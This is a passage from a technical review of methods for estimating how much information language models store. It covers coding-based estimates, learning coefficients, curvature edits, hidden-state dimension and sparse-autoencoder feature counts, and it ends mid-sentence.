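One way to do this is prequential coding, which *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) applied to deep networks. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the next piece of data using the current network's predictions, and both sides then train on that piece. The two networks stay identical, so the sender never has to send the weights. On a collection of small photographs, this method compressed the category labels to 27% of their original size.

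At the end, the receiver has both the data and the trained network. To estimate the network's share, Finzi and colleagues subtract the code length that the finished network would give to the same data:

|P| ≈ Σ [log₂(1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ)) − log₂(1/P_M(Zᵢ))]

Here Zᵢ is the i-th piece of training data, Pᵢ is the network just before it trains on that piece, and P_M is the finished network. On a graph of loss against training data, the sum is the area under the curve and above the final loss.

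Suppose the loss falls in a straight line from 4 bits per token to 2 over a million tokens. The average loss is 3 bits, so the full code takes 3 million bits. The finished network would encode the same text in 2 million bits, which leaves an estimate of 1 million bits for the network. If the loss stayed at 4 throughout, the estimate would be zero. It would also be close to zero if the loss dropped to 2 almost at once, because the network would have had little to learn. Each loss must be measured on data that the network has not yet trained on, since otherwise the curve would also fall when the network memorised random strings.

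This estimate is not rigorous. Both code lengths are upper limits on the shortest possible descriptions, and the difference between two upper limits is not itself a limit. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, replace the subtraction with an actual code for a network, which they construct as follows:

1. A student network generates candidate batches of text, using a random seed that the sender and receiver share.
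2. A teacher network, usually one that is training on real data, picks a candidate in such a way that the picks follow the teacher's own probabilities.
3. The sender transmits only the number of the chosen candidate, and the student trains on that text.
4. The receiver regenerates the candidate from the seed and repeats the same training step, without needing the teacher.

Each step costs about as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student. This is the average number of extra bits it takes to encode the teacher's text with the student's predictions:

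KL = Σ Q(x) · log₂(Q(x)/P(x))

where Q(x) is the teacher's probability for a text x and P(x) is the student's. If the teacher is certain of the next token and the student gives it a probability of one in eight, the divergence is 3 bits. If both treat a coin toss as even, it is zero, so unpredictable detail costs almost nothing. The code length of the student is the sum of these divergences over the whole of training. Choosing a candidate takes a time exponential in the divergence, so Qiu and colleagues don't usually carry out the transmission. They sample directly from the teacher and add up the divergences.

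In Finzi and colleagues' comparisons, the loss-curve estimate was typically several times larger than the teacher–student estimate, although the two correlated well, particularly among similar kinds of data. The million bits in the example might therefore shrink to a few hundred thousand by the second estimate. Even this stricter code is imperfect, because it describes the student, which is an approximate copy of the teacher. It also never gets shorter, so it still counts information that the network learned early and later lost.

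### Text, images and larger networks

Finzi and colleagues applied the teacher–student method to web text, chess games and small greyscale images, using 5 billion tokens of each and networks of up to 160 million parameters. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. The images contained the most information in total, but more than 99% of it was detail the networks could not predict, such as the exact shade of each pixel. Qiu and colleagues added random strings and endlessly repeating strings as controls. Both contained little structure, while images contained a substantial amount and text the most.

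For larger data sets, Finzi and colleagues used published scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. In these formulas, the part of the loss due to limited data shrinks as (D₀/D)^β, where D is the number of training tokens and D₀ and β depend on the kind of data. With unlimited computing power, the loss-curve estimate for a data set of D tokens then comes to

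S = β/(1 − β) · D₀^β · D^(1−β)

For a trillion tokens, their constants give about 90 billion bits of structure for language, or 11 gigabytes. Raw pixels give 1.3 to 5 billion bits, depending on the resolution. Images that another network has converted into visual codes give about 14 billion, and video converted the same way gives about 7.5 billion. Even for language, structure makes up only about 3% of the total description. The other 2.7 trillion bits are detail that the best network would still fail to predict. At 2 bits per parameter, 45 billion parameters would have room for the 90 billion bits of language structure. The loss-curve method probably overstates that number of bits.

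Qiu and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to the same loss and found that the code length shrank as the number of parameters grew a hundredfold. By this measure, the largest of several networks with the same loss holds the least information. Part of the reduction comes from the extra computation that a larger network performs during decoding, and Qiu and colleagues think that smaller networks might compress further if their decoding used as much computation. For language models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the code length was roughly 1 bit per parameter, and this ratio fell as the models grew.

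All these numbers depend on the observer and on how the data are presented. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, notes that the epiplexity of simulated prices can collapse if the learner receives the simulator's code. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on the same chess games written in two formats. Entropy and epiplexity were both higher when the final board came before the moves, which forced the network to work backwards, than when the moves came first.

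They then trained both networks further on two new tasks. The board-first network was clearly better at judging which side was ahead, but it only matched the other network on chess puzzles. Epiplexity measures how much structure the data contains, regardless of task, so a high value does not guarantee that the structure will be useful for a particular task.

### How tightly the data fix the weights

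The trained weights also give some evidence of how much information they hold. A weight holds little information if many values work equally well, and more if even a small change raises the loss, because the data have then fixed it precisely. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models with this kind of redundancy, measures it with the *local learning coefficient*, λ.

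To define λ, take all the settings near the trained weights whose loss is within ε of the trained network's loss. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as ε^λ. In a network with only two weights, a and b, suppose that moving away from the trained values raises the loss by a² + b². The region is then a disc with area πε, so λ = 1. If the rise is a² and b makes no difference, the region is a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. If the rise is a⁴ and b still makes no difference, the strip has width 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. When the data determine all d weights, λ = d/2, and any freedom in the weights lowers λ. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) accordingly describes λ as the effective dimension of the trained solution.

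It takes about λ · log₂(1/ε) bits to pick out a region whose share of the space is ε^λ, so each halving of the tolerance costs another λ bits. Urdshals and colleagues used this to build a two-part code. For n independent samples from a source that the model can represent exactly, they proved that the code exceeds the ideal length by about λ · log n, which is the cost of describing the model precisely enough. A less formal version of the argument predicts how far one can round the weights. For a tolerance of ε, each of the d weights needs about

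(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε) bits

The researchers tested the link on Pythia, a family of open language models, using models of up to 6.9 billion parameters at many stages of training. They rounded each model's weights more and more coarsely until its loss had risen by 0.5, then compared that amount of rounding with the model's estimated coefficient. Models with higher coefficients tolerated less rounding. Over a large range of training stages, a straight line fitted the relationship with an R² of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

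To estimate λ, researchers randomly vary the weights near their trained values and measure the average rise in loss. Urdshals and colleagues warn that the estimate is sensitive to the procedure's settings and probably differs from the true value, which nobody knows for a large transformer. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) says that even for small networks, finding the exact value of λ generally requires a separate mathematical analysis of each model.

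In principle, the coefficient can distinguish solutions that have the same loss. *Patterning* (2026) explains that Bayesian learning favours the solution with the lower λ, and *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies this idea to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and generalises only much later. However, language models learn by gradient descent, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open question whether the theory also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. The coefficient is also a single total, so a higher value means that the data constrain the weights more tightly but does not show whether the extra information consists of rules, common facts or recited passages.

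### Curved directions, flat directions

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for memorised and general content in different parts of the same weights. They used curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends upwards as the weights move in a given direction. For a single memorised passage, the curvature is high in some directions, because a small change to the weights in those directions stops the model from reciting the passage correctly.

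These directions differ from one passage to the next, so their curvature becomes small when averaged over a large body of text. Suppose a direction has a curvature of 100 for one passage in ten thousand and zero for the rest. Its average curvature is 0.01, whereas a direction that every passage uses with a curvature of 1 has an average of 1. Memorised passages therefore tend to depend on directions that look flat on average, while shared mechanisms lie in the curved ones.

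Merullo and colleagues tested this on OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. They ran about 20 million tokens through it. For each table of feed-forward weights, they recorded which inputs tended to occur together and which changes to the outputs affected the loss together. They combined these records to approximate the curvature of every direction in the table. Then, in each of three late layers, they removed the flattest directions from two of the three tables, keeping the sharper ones that together accounted for 60% of the total curvature.

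Before the edit, the model completed 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word. Afterwards it completed 3.4%. On historical quotations, which played no part in tuning the edit, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Prediction of ordinary text became somewhat worse, with perplexity rising from 19.0 to 22.8. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
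|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

Factual recall falls between reasoning and recitation, and how common a fact is seems to matter. Accuracy changed by only a few points on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but dropped by 78% on company chief executives, one of the rarest relations. This fits the earlier point about the phone table, since a fact that many documents use behaves more like shared structure.

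Flat directions do not necessarily store memorised material. On one arithmetic word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The original model may have memorised such sums, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that few texts use. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open. They also caution that removed passages may resurface after further training. Their method sorts the contents of the weights but does not measure them in bits. *CurvDelta* (2026) instead confines new learning and deliberate unlearning to the flat directions.

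### Access to the weights and the training run

Each method depends on information that a model's ordinary users don't have:

| Method | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Loss-curve estimate of epiplexity | The loss on fresh data throughout training |
| Teacher–student code | A training run for the student, with a teacher trained alongside it or saved at many stages |
| Local learning coefficient | The finished weights and a sample of text on which to compute the loss |
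| Separation by curvature | The finished weights, a large sample of text, and some known memorised passages for choosing which layers to edit |

Someone who downloads an open model can apply the last two methods but cannot recover the loss curve from the finished weights, so the developer has to publish it or somebody has to repeat the training. They can also distill the model into a new student, but the resulting code describes the student rather than the original model. None of the four methods works for users who can reach a closed model only through its text output.

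## The dimension of hidden states

The most literal version of the argument from representations equates complexity with dimension. It holds that a model whose hidden states vary in more independent ways must store more knowledge. Researchers use "dimension" for several different quantities, so we first need to separate them.

### Width, effective rank and intrinsic dimension

Width, the number of values in a hidden state, is the simplest measure of dimension. A designer fixes it before training, so it doesn't reflect what the model learns. Hidden states with 4,096 values can vary in at most 4,096 independent directions.

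Effective rank, which Wei and colleagues used to compare models, measures how evenly the states use those directions. If pᵢ is the share of the variance that lies along the i-th independent direction, then

H = Σ pᵢ · ln(1/pᵢ)

effective rank = e^H

H, the matrix entropy, has the same form as Shannon's entropy, but the pᵢ are shares of variance instead of probabilities of messages, so H does not count bits of knowledge. Suppose the states vary along 100 directions, with 90% of the variance in one direction and the rest split evenly among the other 99. H is then about 0.78 and the effective rank is 2.2, even though describing the states exactly would require all 100 directions.

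*Layer by Layer* uses matrix entropy as its main measure, without subtracting the average first, so its values are not directly comparable with those of Wei and colleagues. It applies the formula both to the states of all the tokens in a single prompt and to a set containing one averaged state for each of many prompts. The size of the set also limits the effective rank. Twenty states cannot span more than twenty directions, so a prompt of twenty tokens has an effective rank of at most 20, however much the model stores.

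Intrinsic dimension allows for curved shapes. A coiled wire extends in three directions, but one number, the distance along the wire, is enough to specify any point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is 1. Nobody can see the shape of a set of points in 4,096 dimensions, so researchers estimate its intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring points. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) sets out the steps of a common method, TwoNN, which needs only each point's two nearest neighbours:

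1. For each state, find the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and the distance r₂ to its second nearest, and compute the ratio μ = r₂/r₁.
2. Sort the ratios. For each one, compute F, the fraction of states whose ratio is no larger.
3. Plot −ln(1 − F) against ln μ and fit a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the estimated dimension, d.

The method works because the fraction of points with a ratio above μ is μ^(−d) when points are spread evenly through d dimensions. Along a line, half of all points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first, but in ten dimensions only about one point in a thousand does. So a high estimate means that a typical point's nearest neighbours are all at nearly the same distance. Two other popular estimators, MLE and GRIDE, apply the same idea to more distant neighbours.

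"Intrinsic dimension" also refers to a property of a task. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, define it as the smallest number of trainable parameters with which a given pretrained model can reach a set accuracy on the task. They froze the weights of Gemma-3 4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, and trained adjustments of various sizes on school-level word problems. Reaching the same accuracy took 5.2 billion trainable parameters when the training examples contained only the final answers, and about 2 million when they included solutions written out by a larger Gemma model. The first figure can exceed the size of the model because each adjustment is a product of two tables of numbers.

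Across fourteen ways of writing the solutions, a lower task dimension was associated with better results on new problems. Task dimension measures how far the weights have to change, so it can be low because a model already stores most of what a task requires. Both task dimension and the local learning coefficient from the previous section describe the weights rather than the hidden states, although researchers sometimes call the coefficient a dimension too.

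### From layer to layer and over training

*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* applied all three neighbour-based estimators to 28 open models. It used multiple-choice questions on grammar, news topics, academic subjects and causal reasoning, and took the state at the last token of each prompt, where the model produces its answer. In most models, the dimension of what the feed-forward layers add to the state rises through the early layers, peaks near the middle and then falls. The peak usually comes at or just before the layer where the right answer becomes readable when the state is converted directly into token probabilities. The dimension of the accumulated states changes more gradually.

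The estimates fell in the narrow range given earlier, whatever the models' size or number of layers. The narrowest models were as wide as the smallest GPT-2, and the widest were as wide as a typical model with around 7 billion parameters, more than 50 times as many as the smallest GPT-2 has. The larger models store far more knowledge than the smaller ones, unless they leave almost all of their extra capacity unused, yet the estimated dimension of their states falls in the same range.

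Within the Llama family, models with a lower dimension at the last layer tended to be more accurate, which is the opposite of the pattern that would support the argument. However, the strength of this relationship varied widely across question sets, and the relationship disappeared when the comparison covered every model that scored above the baseline. The study describes last-layer dimension as a very weak guide to accuracy.

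Training doesn't steadily raise dimension either. *Layer by Layer* tracked Pythia-410M throughout training. The entropy of the states within a prompt fell steadily in the middle layers and changed little in the earliest layers after the initial phase. Among Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters, entropy dipped more in the middle layers of the larger models. More training and more parameters both allow a model to store more, but on this measure both made the middle layers' states more compact.

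One study finds a peak in the middle of the network and the other a dip, but the results are compatible because the studies examined different sets of points. *Layer by Layer* measured how widely the tokens of a single prompt are spread, whereas the intrinsic-dimension study compared the final states of many different prompts. A network can draw the tokens of each text together while it moves different texts apart. The shape of the curve also varies between models. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) measured matrix entropy in two models to find informative layers for speeding up text generation. In Llama-3.1-8B, entropy started high, dropped sharply and then climbed to a peak around layer 27. In Qwen3-4B, it also started high, fell and rose again, with its peak at layer 28.

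The layers also differ in how useful their states are. *Layer by Layer* used the states from each layer as numerical summaries of texts in 32 tasks, such as sorting texts into categories and grouping similar ones. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last layer, by 2% to 16% on average. This makes it harder to infer how much a model knows from the dimension of its states. The layers give different dimensions even though the model's weights hold a single amount of knowledge, and there is no obvious reason to choose any one layer's dimension to represent the whole model.

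The training objective appears to matter more than the kind of data. BERT, a language model that processes the words on both sides of a gap, kept high entropy throughout its layers. Most of the image models in the study had no dip in entropy in the middle layers, but AIM, which predicts an image patch by patch in order, had one like Pythia's. Further training can raise or lower entropy. Of two versions of Llama3-8B adapted to summarise texts numerically, one had higher entropy than the original and the other had lower, although both had become less sensitive to small changes in spelling.

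### What the estimators measure

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* raises a more basic objection to the layer-by-layer curves. Almost every component of a neural network is a Lipschitz function, meaning the distance between two outputs is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between their inputs. Such a function can squash a sheet into a line, but it cannot spread a line into a sheet. The true intrinsic dimension therefore cannot rise from one layer to the next, yet the estimates rise in the early layers of both image and language models.

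Researchers already knew that these estimators underestimate high dimensions, and they often treated the results as lower bounds. The theorem shows that the shape of the curve is unreliable too, since a consistent bias would not turn a flat or falling curve into a rising one. For language models, the true dimension is exactly zero, because the vocabulary is finite and every text has a finite length, so the possible states form a countable set of separate points.

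The same study looked for what does change the estimates. It ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B and found that the final states of different prompts move further apart from layer to layer. In the early layers, a state's near and far neighbours move away from it by similar amounts. Suppose its two nearest neighbours are at distances of 10 and 11, and both move 10 units further away. The ratio of the distances falls from 1.1 to 1.05. If these are the typical ratios before and after, this spreading alone raises the TwoNN estimate from about 7 to about 14.

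Width could not explain the pattern, because every layer in all three models has a width of 4,096. The average angle between states hardly changed either. But matrix entropy closely followed the estimated dimension, rising early and falling later. The study concludes that the estimates probably reflect how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions, which effective rank measures directly.

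The theorem concerns the limit in which neighbourhoods shrink to nothing, and a sample of 10,000 states never comes close to that limit. The estimates can still describe a real feature of how the states are arranged at the scale of the gaps between them. The argument's first premise, that hidden states have a measurable complexity, therefore holds, but only at that scale. We cannot read an estimate of 20 as the number of coordinates the model uses, let alone as a measure of how much knowledge it stores.

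The measured dimension of hidden states can depend on the mix of words in the sample. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) compared nouns with prepositions in Qwen3-8B, using the states at the last word of texts that ended in one or the other. Nouns had clearly higher dimension in nearly every layer, but the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When the researchers used 25 words of each kind, with 400 examples of each word, prepositions had the higher dimension. The first result therefore may not mean that the model has richer knowledge of nouns.

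The reversal comes from which neighbours the estimator uses. States for the same word in different contexts form a cluster. Suppose a sample of N states covers n words equally, so that each word has N/n states, and the estimator looks as far as the k-th nearest neighbour. If k is smaller than N/n, all of these neighbours can belong to the same word, and the estimate describes how that word varies with context. If k is larger, some neighbours must belong to other words, and the estimate begins to describe how the words are arranged relative to one another. The switch begins at

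n = N/k

For 10,000 states and k = 128, this is about 78 words. The first comparison had fewer prepositions than that and far more nouns, so the two estimates measured different things.

Osman and colleagues tested the formula on samples of 1 to 10,000 different nouns and found the switch where the formula predicts, in eight models with up to 12 billion parameters. Samples with more nouns had lower dimension below the switch and higher dimension above it. The rise with the number of nouns levelled off, and at the largest scale the curves for 2,500 and 5,000 nouns were almost the same. The peak in the middle layers appeared on both sides of the switch, so it is probably a real feature of these networks. A second, sharper peak near the output appeared only at the switch, and the researchers regard it as an artefact.

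### Fifty thousand facts in nineteen dimensions

Basareh and colleagues ran the most direct test of the second premise, that models which store more have more complex hidden states. Unlike the researchers in the studies above, they knew how much their models stored, because they invented the facts. Each fact links a subject and a relation to an object, as "Paris" and "capital of" link to "France", but the objects are random. Every subject, relation and object has its own token.

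Basareh and colleagues used a GPT-2-style network with one layer and searched for the smallest width at which it could learn a whole data set perfectly. A run succeeded only if the network answered every question correctly and kept doing so for 50 training steps in a row. They tuned the learning rate, its schedule and several other settings separately for each data set, and averaged the smallest widths over three runs:

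| Facts | Total information (bits) | Smallest width | Share of parameters in the embedding table | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 176 | 3.3 | 25% | 0.72 |
| 780 | 6,257 | 9.0 | 68% | 1.80 |
| 6,240 | 68,780 | 14.3 | 92% | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 700,000 | 19.0 | 99% | 2.18 |

From the second row to the last, the information grows 112-fold and the width barely doubles. The best fit, using natural logarithms, is

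d = 2.756 · ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

where d is the width and N the number of facts. For large N, doubling the number of facts adds about two to the width. Effective rank can never exceed width, so the states of the network that stored 700,000 bits have an effective rank of at most 19.

The fourth column shows that most of the facts must be stored in the embedding table instead. The network uses each token's row in this table both to represent the token in the input and to score it as a possible answer. In the largest network, the table has about 316,000 parameters, while the rest of the network has only 4,617. Even at 32 bits each, those 4,617 parameters could hold no more than about 148,000 of the 700,000 bits. The table grew along with the data, which kept the total near the 2 bits per parameter found in other experiments.

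As in the phone-table example, a narrow state is enough because it handles one question at a time. Here it has to select one object out of 16,640, which takes about 14 bits.

A second experiment shows even more clearly that width is a poor measure of stored information. Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 but varied the number of entities and relations. With 9,216 entities and one relation, the data contained about 121,000 bits, and a width of 6 was enough. With 144 entities and 64 relations, the data contained only about 66,000 bits, but the network needed a width of 46, almost eight times as much. A likely reason is that with one relation, each entity's row only has to supply one answer, whereas with 64 relations the layer has to combine the same few rows in many different ways. The total number of parameters is a much better guide to the amount of information stored.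 The network had about 56,000 parameters in the first case and 36,000 in the second, or 2.2 and 1.8 bits per parameter.

Depth can also change how many facts a network memorises, even at a fixed width. At a width of 8, the largest data set that a network could memorise averaged 730 facts with one layer and 4,850 with sixteen. The gain per layer shrank with depth, but the deeper networks came closer to using up their training budget, so longer training might have raised their totals.

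These results support only limited conclusions about large models, because the networks are tiny, the data are artificial triples, and the logarithmic law was tested only on sets of 45 to 49,920 facts. A power law, in which width grows as a fixed power of the number of facts, fits acceptably up to 6,240 facts, and only the larger data sets rule it out. Basareh and colleagues found similar growth in the newer OLMo-3 architecture, which memorised 6,240 facts at a width of 6 instead of 14.3, but they did not take those tests far enough to distinguish the two laws. They also mention concurrent work by Ravfogel and others that fitted a logarithmic curve to the same kind of relationship.

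The result also depends on careful training. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the required width grew roughly as the three-quarters power of the number of facts. At that rate, 64 times as many facts would require about 23 times the width.

The most important limit of these experiments is that new facts bring new tokens, and each new token adds a row of parameters. A commercial language model has a fixed vocabulary and spells most names with several tokens, so it has to store additional facts in its layers. The second experiment does not test whether width would still grow logarithmically in such a model, as the paper reporting it acknowledges. In the linear memory that Barnfield and colleagues analysed, where keys and targets are fixed in advance, width has to grow roughly as the square root of the number of facts. The widths of two networks could therefore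 indicate something about how much each stores, provided both are known to be full and to have the same design and depth.

This would still be an inference from the number of weights, with width as a proxy. Designers can also add parameters without adding width, as they did with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, A.X K2 and Kimi K3. The second premise is not true in general, because a network can store vastly more without a comparable increase in the dimension of its states, and one that stores less can need wider states.

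### Features with unequal shares of variance

Effective rank would be a flawed measure of stored knowledge even if that knowledge did show up somewhere in the states. It weights each direction by its variance, which is a poor guide to how much a network relies on that direction.

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two independent features of a list of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly, even on lists outside the training data. The researchers then calculated how much of the variance in the hidden states just before the output each feature explained.

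In a later summary, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over half of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. On a plot of the two directions with the most variance, the states formed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature was barely visible. Anyone who looked only at that plot would conclude that the network had learned just the easy feature.

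If each feature had a single direction and nothing else varied, a ten-to-one split would give an effective rank of about 1.4 and an even split would give 2, even though the network would store the same knowledge in both cases. Effective rank can also overstate how much the network stores. This network's output depends on only two directions, so variance in any other direction raises the effective rank without affecting its answers.

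The network used the weak signal to produce its answers. When Lampinen and colleagues shifted the hidden states along the direction for the hard feature, the network's answers about that feature reversed, but its answers about the easy feature did not change. Reversing the answers took a smaller shift for the hard feature than for the easy one.

Part of the imbalance came from the order of learning. When the researchers trained the networks on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, although the easy feature still dominated. Another part arose because a hard feature can be computed in many different ways, which spreads its variance over several patterns. A feature present in a tenth of the examples also explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them, again with perfect accuracy on both. In transformers trained on artificial English sentences, features with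 many possible values, such as which noun was the subject, explained much more variance near the output than features with two values, such as whether that noun was plural.

These experiments used small networks, and the pattern has exceptions. In some image networks, an object's shape accounted for more variance than its colour, although shape was harder to learn, and one combination of training settings slightly favoured the hard feature. *Representation biases* reports that concurrent work has found similar imbalances in larger models trained on more natural data. If frequency has the same effect in language models, the extra facts a very well-informed model stores would be especially hard to detect in its effective rank, because most of them are rare.

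Computer scientists have also designed an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a program calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it at any step. The intermediate results look like noise to anyone without the key, yet they contain everything the calculation needs. Lampinen and colleagues argue from this example that the visible pattern of a system's states doesn't logically have to correspond to what the system computes. They don't suggest that language models encrypt their states, and they note that the technique is too slow for many practical uses.

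### Dimension and the input

The third premise requires that nothing else changes the dimension as much as stored knowledge does. We can test this by giving a single trained model different inputs, which keeps its stored knowledge constant.

In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared the intrinsic dimension of hidden states for different types of sentence in six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. In one comparison, the sentences joined four short clauses either with "and" or with "that", which nests each clause inside the one before. The words were otherwise the same. From around the middle layers onwards, the nested sentences had clearly higher dimension in all six models.

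Other kinds of difficulty affected dimension differently. Sentences with a clause inserted between subject and verb, such as "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting", had higher dimension than simpler versions, but mostly in the earlier layers. In later layers the difference disappeared, and in four of the models it reversed. Ambiguous sentences tended to have slightly higher dimension than unambiguous ones. The researchers conclude that intrinsic dimension is a useful marker of linguistic complexity.

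The maximum dimension in these experiments mostly increased with the length of the input. It was highest for ordinary passages of 100 words, lower for the 18-word sentences, and lowest for the two sets that averaged 8 and 13 words. Those two sets were about equal, probably because one contained fewer sentences. A researcher can therefore raise the dimension of a model's states by choosing longer texts, and perhaps just by collecting more of them.

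Other changes to the input have similar effects. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* found that adding worked examples to a prompt lowered the dimension at the last layer across its 28 models. In Pythia-410M, *Layer by Layer* found that repeated tokens sharply reduced entropy in the middle layers, while random tokens raised it in the first few. Random tokens therefore make the early states look more complex, even though such a prompt contains almost nothing that the model's knowledge applies to.

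The weights and the knowledge they hold stayed the same in all these cases, so the third premise fails too. The dimension of hidden states tracks how a model spreads a particular set of inputs over the available directions at a particular layer. It is therefore useful for locating where in a network a sentence's structure begins to matter, or where the model settles on an answer. To estimate how much the model stores, we would need a quantity that changes when the weights gain or lose a fact, but not when a question gets longer.

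## Counting the features inside a model

The number of concepts a model has learned might be a quantity of this kind. A model that has learned about Rwanda presumably represents it somehow, and a longer question does not add to the concepts the model has learned. If researchers could list every feature a model represents, a longer list might indicate more stored knowledge. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published lists of millions of features.

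### More directions than dimensions

Most work on features assumes that a network represents each one as a direction. When the feature is present, a layer adds a multiple of a fixed list of numbers to the hidden state, and later layers detect the feature by measuring how far the state extends in that direction. If the directions had to be exactly perpendicular, a state of 4,096 numbers would have room for only 4,096 features. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, networks represent many more by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* calls superposition relatively uncomplicated but points out that people often state the assumption that features are directions vaguely. That vagueness causes much of the difficulty in counting features.

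Three dimensions have room for only three perpendicular lines, but the six lines that join opposite corners of a twenty-sided die all cross at 63 degrees. In higher dimensions, lines can be far more numerous and much closer to perpendicular. Suppose we make directions at random by setting each of d numbers to +1 or −1. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their overlap, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for identical. For two random directions it is typically about 1/√d in size, which for d = 4,096 is 1/64, or within a degree of perpendicular. The chance that a given pair overlaps by more than ε is at most 2e^(−dε²/2). Adding up this chance over all pairs shows that there must be a set of at least

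N = e^(dε²/4)

directions in which no pair overlaps by more than ε. With d = 4,096, a permitted overlap of 0.1 gives about 28,000 directions, and 0.15 gives about ten billion.

When features overlap, each active feature slightly disturbs the reading of every other. If 100 other features of equal strength are active, each contributes a random error of about 1/64, and together these add up to about √100/64, or 0.16. A present feature then reads close to 1 and an absent one close to 0. With 10,000 active features, the error would be about 1.6, which is too large to tell present features from absent ones. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once. This is plausible for concepts, since most sentences mention neither Rwanda nor Amelia Earhart.

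### Training a sparse autoencoder

If the hypothesis is right, the width of a model puts no useful limit on its number of features, and researchers have to find them. They usually do so with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the hidden states of the first. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied one to a language model with a single layer. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, at that time Anthropic's medium-sized model. It works as follows:

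1. Researchers run a large body of text through the language model and record the state x at one layer for every token.
2. They choose the number of entries in a dictionary. Each entry i has a direction dᵢ of length 1, which training will adjust.
3. An encoder computes a strength fᵢ for each entry from the state and sets any negative strength to zero.
4. A decoder rebuilds the state by adding up the directions in proportion to their strengths, plus a constant list of numbers b: x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ.
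5. Training adjusts the whole autoencoder to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real state and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which favours explanations that use few entries. Suppose a state extends a distance s in one entry's direction and no other entry helps to rebuild it. If the entry is given strength f, the loss is (s − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = s − λ/2, or at f = 0 if s is below λ/2. With λ = 2, a distance of 3 gives a strength of 2, and a distance of 0.5 gives a strength of 0. The researchers choose λ, which determines how strong a feature must be for the autoencoder to detect it.

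To interpret an entry, researchers look at the texts that activate it most. One entry for Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When Templeton and colleagues held the entry's strength at ten times its usual maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

The word "feature" can mean either something the language model represents or an entry in the dictionary. Only the entries are easy to count, and researchers choose their number in advance. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on the same layer of 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. Of these entries, 2%, 35% and 65% respectively were dead, meaning that they stayed inactive over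 a sample of ten million tokens. That leaves about 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live entries, so the largest count for the same layer is nearly twelve times the smallest. The count of live entries also depends on the training procedure, which Templeton and colleagues expected to improve.

### The London boroughs

Templeton and colleagues tested how complete their dictionaries were. They gave the model a phrase that named a concept and took the five dictionary entries that were most active at the phrase's last token. A language model described what each entry responded to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept.

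When asked, Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. Yet the researchers found entries for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest dictionary. London has 32 boroughs, so an estimate of the model's knowledge based on the dictionary would miss about 13 that the model could name.

The state can contain information even if no entry for it was found. Templeton and colleagues point out that one entry for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. The model may represent some boroughs through such combinations, or those boroughs may have entries that were not among the five most active.

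Frequency explains much of what the dictionaries include. The researchers looked for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of its own entry was slightly below

1 / (number of live entries)

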